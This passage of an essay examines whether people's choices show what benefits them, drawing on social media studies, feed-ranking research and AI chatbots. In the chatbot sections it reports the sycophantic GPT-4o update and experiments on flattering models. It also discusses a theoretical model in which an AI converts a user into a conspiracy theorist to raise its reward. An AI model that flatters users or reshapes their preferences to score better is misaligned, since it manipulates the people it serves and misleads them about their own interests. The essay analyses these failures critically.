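The brief estimates that overuse costs each person $4.62 over three weeks. At 48 excess minutes a day, that is less than 30 cents per hour of excess use. The total for all American users is about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the benefit from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Economists usually calculate such benefits from what people would pay for a platform or accept to give it up, so the comparison still takes some choices at face value. But it suggests that a person's use of social media may be fair evidence that she benefits from it overall, though poor evidence that she benefits from the 48 excess minutes.

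When someone sets a limit on their phone use in the morning but chooses another half-hour at midnight, the participants' reports help a little in deciding which choice to follow. Participants with limits or payments said they were less likely to lose sleep because of their phones or to use them mindlessly, which supports the morning choice. But the small effects on well-being suggest that which choice is followed doesn't matter very much for most people.

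### Evidence from feeds

We can also ask people whether they want what an algorithm picks for them. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). One set contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user, based on predictions of what she would reply to, share or linger over. The other contained the ten latest tweets from accounts she followed. The user then saw both sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether she wanted to see tweets like it.

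Overall, users rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. However, they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the other set. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and the tweets it chose left users feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

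So engagement did reasonably well as a guide to what people said they wanted, except in politics. What people say they want also has its problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' answers, the selection became less angry, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. A person may sincerely want a feed that insults only her opponents, and it might still not be good for her. (The new ranking had only about 20 tweets per user to work with, so a larger pool might have given a better result.)

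The kind of engagement matters too. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They asked users to rate the importance of basic values such as tradition and caring, then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted among those posts had an average correlation of −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was greater for Democrats, and it disappeared for Republicans when the study was repeated.

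To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues examined how people engaged with the posts. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values well. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An algorithm with those weights could show someone more posts she objects to because she keeps replying to them. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether this causes the mismatch, and only 149 people provided the data on individual likes, reposts and replies.

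If they are right, the trouble in this case comes more from treating a reply as a request for similar posts than from relying on behaviour. Ruth's reply to a post she hates expresses something she cares about, and a friend who read it would know what that was. The algorithm's designers could give replies less weight, but they would need a reason from outside the engagement data, such as users' statements of what they value.

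### Chatbots that flatter

A rater comparing two chatbot answers has more time to think than someone scrolling through clips, but her ratings can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose her score for an answer is its usefulness plus its flattery. At first, every answer has a flattery of about 1, and usefulness ranges from 2 to 6. The most useful answers get the highest scores, so an engineer who checks the ratings will find them reliable. But they are reliable only while flattery stays the same across answers. If training then produces an answer with a usefulness of 4 and a flattery of 5, it scores 9 and beats the most useful earlier answer, which scored about 7.

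Carroll, Foote and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning from human feedback in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). People rate an answer after reading it, so without special measures the training rewards the answer for anything that wins them over, including flattering them, sounding authoritative and hiding information.

OpenAI has described a case of this in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and the new version praised users excessively and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main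 reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, the new version had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results.

Controlled experiments also suggest that people like flattering models that may serve them badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, those who got a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated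 its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

These experiments don't show that the flattered participants were worse off. Some may have been right about the conflict, and those who said they wouldn't apologise may have changed their minds by the next day. It's also possible to exaggerate how much people like flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, but chose the correct one more often.

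The GPT-4o episode gives some reason for optimism about users' judgement. Users gave the same product both thumbs-up ratings and complaints, and the complaints seem to have been the better evidence. A user may rate one pleasant answer highly but notice over several days that the chatbot praises every idea they have. An engineer who wants to learn from users would therefore do better to ask them after a week, or after they have acted on the advice, than at the end of each answer. This would help less with users who never find out that the advice was bad.

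### Learning to want little

So far, Ruth's preferences have stayed the same while a system found better ways to get her to choose. But circumstances can also change what people want. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), Sen described people in lasting hardship, such as landless labourers and dominated housewives, who learn to take pleasure in small mercies because they can't bear to keep wanting what they have no chance of getting. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. If we judged these people's lives by how far they get what they want, we might conclude they were doing well.

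Sen cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said that their health was poor or indifferent. The widows were a particularly deprived group, and Sen took their answers to show how little they had learned to expect.

Choices can adapt in the same way as the reports in the survey. A woman who has never expected medical care may not ask for it when a clinic opens. Bernheim argues that choices can correct reports of happiness. That argument works for people with colostomies who still want to reverse the operation, but not for people who have stopped wanting anything better.

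Excluding mistaken choices doesn't fix this either. The woman may know exactly what the clinic offers and still think it isn't for people like her. A defender of corrected preferences could ask what she would want if she had grown up with better prospects, but that would replace her preferences with those of a rather different person. Sen preferred to look at what people are able to do and be, for instance whether they can get enough to eat and move about freely.

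A person who loses the use of her legs and comes to love painting has also adapted, and it would be insulting to dismiss her love of painting as a symptom. Adaptation is a reason to look for other evidence about how someone's life is going, but it doesn't show that their new preferences are worthless.

### When the system changes what people want

Poverty can lead people to stop complaining. A system trained to satisfy people can also, in effect, track who has stopped complaining and adjust its behavior so that more people do. Carroll and colleagues study this with a model in which a person's reward function can change over time and depend on what the AI does.

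In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them. The first time the system shows him one, he values the experience at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he values each one at +100. After three steps, the total is

$$-100+100+100=100$$

and it grows by 100 with every further step. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will therefore convert him. It doesn't need a goal of changing Bob, because his preferences are just another part of the world that affects its score. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases with two possible reward functions. If the average reward after changing the person is higher than the best average without changing her, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change her.

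The obvious remedy is to score the system by preferences it can't alter. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find a problem with each.

| Whose preferences score the system | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those she has at the start | She may be unable to change her mind, or may come to hate what she wanted |
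| Those she would have had without the system | The system can't aim to help her improve on them |
| Hers at each moment, as long as the system doesn't affect them | There may be almost nothing useful it can do |
| Hers at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Some harmful influence, such as clickbait, pays off at once |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide which set that is |
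| Every set she could come to have, each doing at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often the system can only do nothing |

The third rule, that an assistant should serve a person's initial preferences, fails in cases like Derek's. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The assistant will encourage him to become one, and once he is a poet he will hate it. The assistant will keep encouraging him, because it still serves the preferences he had before he tried it.

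The last and most cautious rule allows the system to influence a person only if all her possible selves would consider the influence no worse than inaction. This prevents the system from converting Bob, but it could also prevent a tutor from interesting a bored student in mathematics if the bored student would object.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and often good, so designers should try to govern it. They propose that a system aim for a person's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, within limits on how it may change her. One limit sets a maximum amount of conflict the system may cause over time between different layers of her preferences, such as her immediate wants, her practical goals and the sort of person she takes herself to be. Another requires that she endorse the whole process when she looks back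 on it.

Bob's case shows why the second limit isn't enough. Kanwal and Tran define endorsement by the preferences a person ends up with, and Bob ends up a conspiracy theorist who is glad the system converted him. They also want people's values to rest on good evidence and people to be protected from manipulation, which would rule out Bob's conversion. But to apply those limits, somebody has to know that the conspiracy theories are false or recognise the method as manipulation, and the record of Bob's choices shows neither. The proposal is explicitly a sketch, and it leaves open how to measure these things and how much conflict to tolerate.

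### Is it good for people to get what a system has made them want?

Ruan (2026) observes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. Suppose Ruth's assistant has spent months persuading her to like a game show, and she now watches it every night. How much does her watching it tell us about whether the show is good for her?

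How strongly Ruth's watching a show suggests that it is good for her depends on how likely she would be to watch it if it weren't. Suppose that, given a neutral list of programmes, she would watch the show nightly with a probability of 60% if it was good for her and 15% if it wasn't. Starting from even odds, a designer who saw her watching it could be 80% confident that it was good for her. This evidence gets weaker as an assistant gets better at making her want the show whether or not it is good for her. Such an assistant might raise the two probabilities to 90% and 85%, and the designer could then be only about 51% confident, barely more than before seeing her watch.

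If choice is evidence of welfare, we can give less weight to preferences that the system produced. That is harder to justify for someone who thinks that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. Parfit imagined giving someone a lifetime's supply of an addictive drug that brings no pleasure but leaves him with a strong desire for another dose every morning. If each satisfied desire makes a life better, and stronger desires count for more, the addict has gained a great deal. Few people would accept the drug as a favour. A defender could refuse to count desires that the person didn't want to have, but Bob, once converted, is happy with his new desire for conspiracies, so that restriction would exclude the addict's desires but not Bob's.

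An objector could reply that every preference has causes outside the person who holds it. Ruth likes crime series because her mother did, and the sea because of a school trip. If we distrust preferences because they have outside causes, we will have to distrust all of them.

The objection is right that an outside cause doesn't discredit a preference, so it makes no sense to look for Ruth's "natural" preferences and serve only those. But the argument about the game show depends on whether the process would have made her want the show even if it had been bad for her, not on whether some preferences are uncaused. Her brother usually recommends novels he thinks she'll enjoy, and she puts down any she finds dull, so his influence tends to last only when the book suits her. A system scored on whether she keeps watching has no such check unless its designers build one.

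This answer also applies to human influence. If a cigarette company makes people want to smoke, that desire is weak evidence that smoking benefits them. An AI system differs mainly in that it can try many approaches on each person, keep whichever works, and do the same for millions of others.

We can't tell from the numbers in a model which sort of influence we are looking at. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of Bob's example would also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable, such as one where Bob dreads his first piano lesson and then comes to love playing. To distinguish the piano case from the conspiracy case, we have to look at how the change came about, including whether Bob learned something true, could have stopped easily, and would still approve if he knew why the system had chosen him.

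An engineer could test some of this by having the assistant stop recommending the game show for two months, tell Ruth how it had promoted the show, and leave it on the menu beside her old favourites. If she went back to it, that would be better evidence than all the nights she watched it while the assistant was promoting it. The habits that Allcott and colleagues found lasted at least six weeks, so a break of a few days wouldn't be enough.

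### What developers say they are aiming for

Leading developers don't claim that their models should simply give people whatever they choose. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. It says Claude should consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It also says Claude shouldn't flatter people or try to maximise how much they use or depend on it, and should encourage only the kind of reliance they would endorse on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec, which has a similar purpose, says that the assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them or always agree with them.

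These aims are closer to corrected preferences and well-being than to revealed preference, but the training signals are more mixed. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to write training examples and rank possible answers, so part of the signal comes from a written standard. The company also listed human feedback among its methods in its 2025 report on Claude 4. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said its reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them.

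In an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI also described how it judges ChatGPT's success. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. But it also said it looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that the product is useful enough to come back to.

Return visits are probably a better sign of users' welfare than time spent, since Kleinberg and colleagues' reflective user decides whether to open the app but not always when to close it. But she opens it whenever she expects any benefit at all, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the model that flattered them. To know whether its users were better off, a company would have to check return visits against something else, such as how the advice turned out.

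A written standard can help only if it has enough influence on training. OpenAI's Model Spec already instructed models not to be sycophantic in February 2025, two months before the GPT-4o update. The Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe what the companies want, but neither specifies how much weight training gives to the written standard relative to people's approval.
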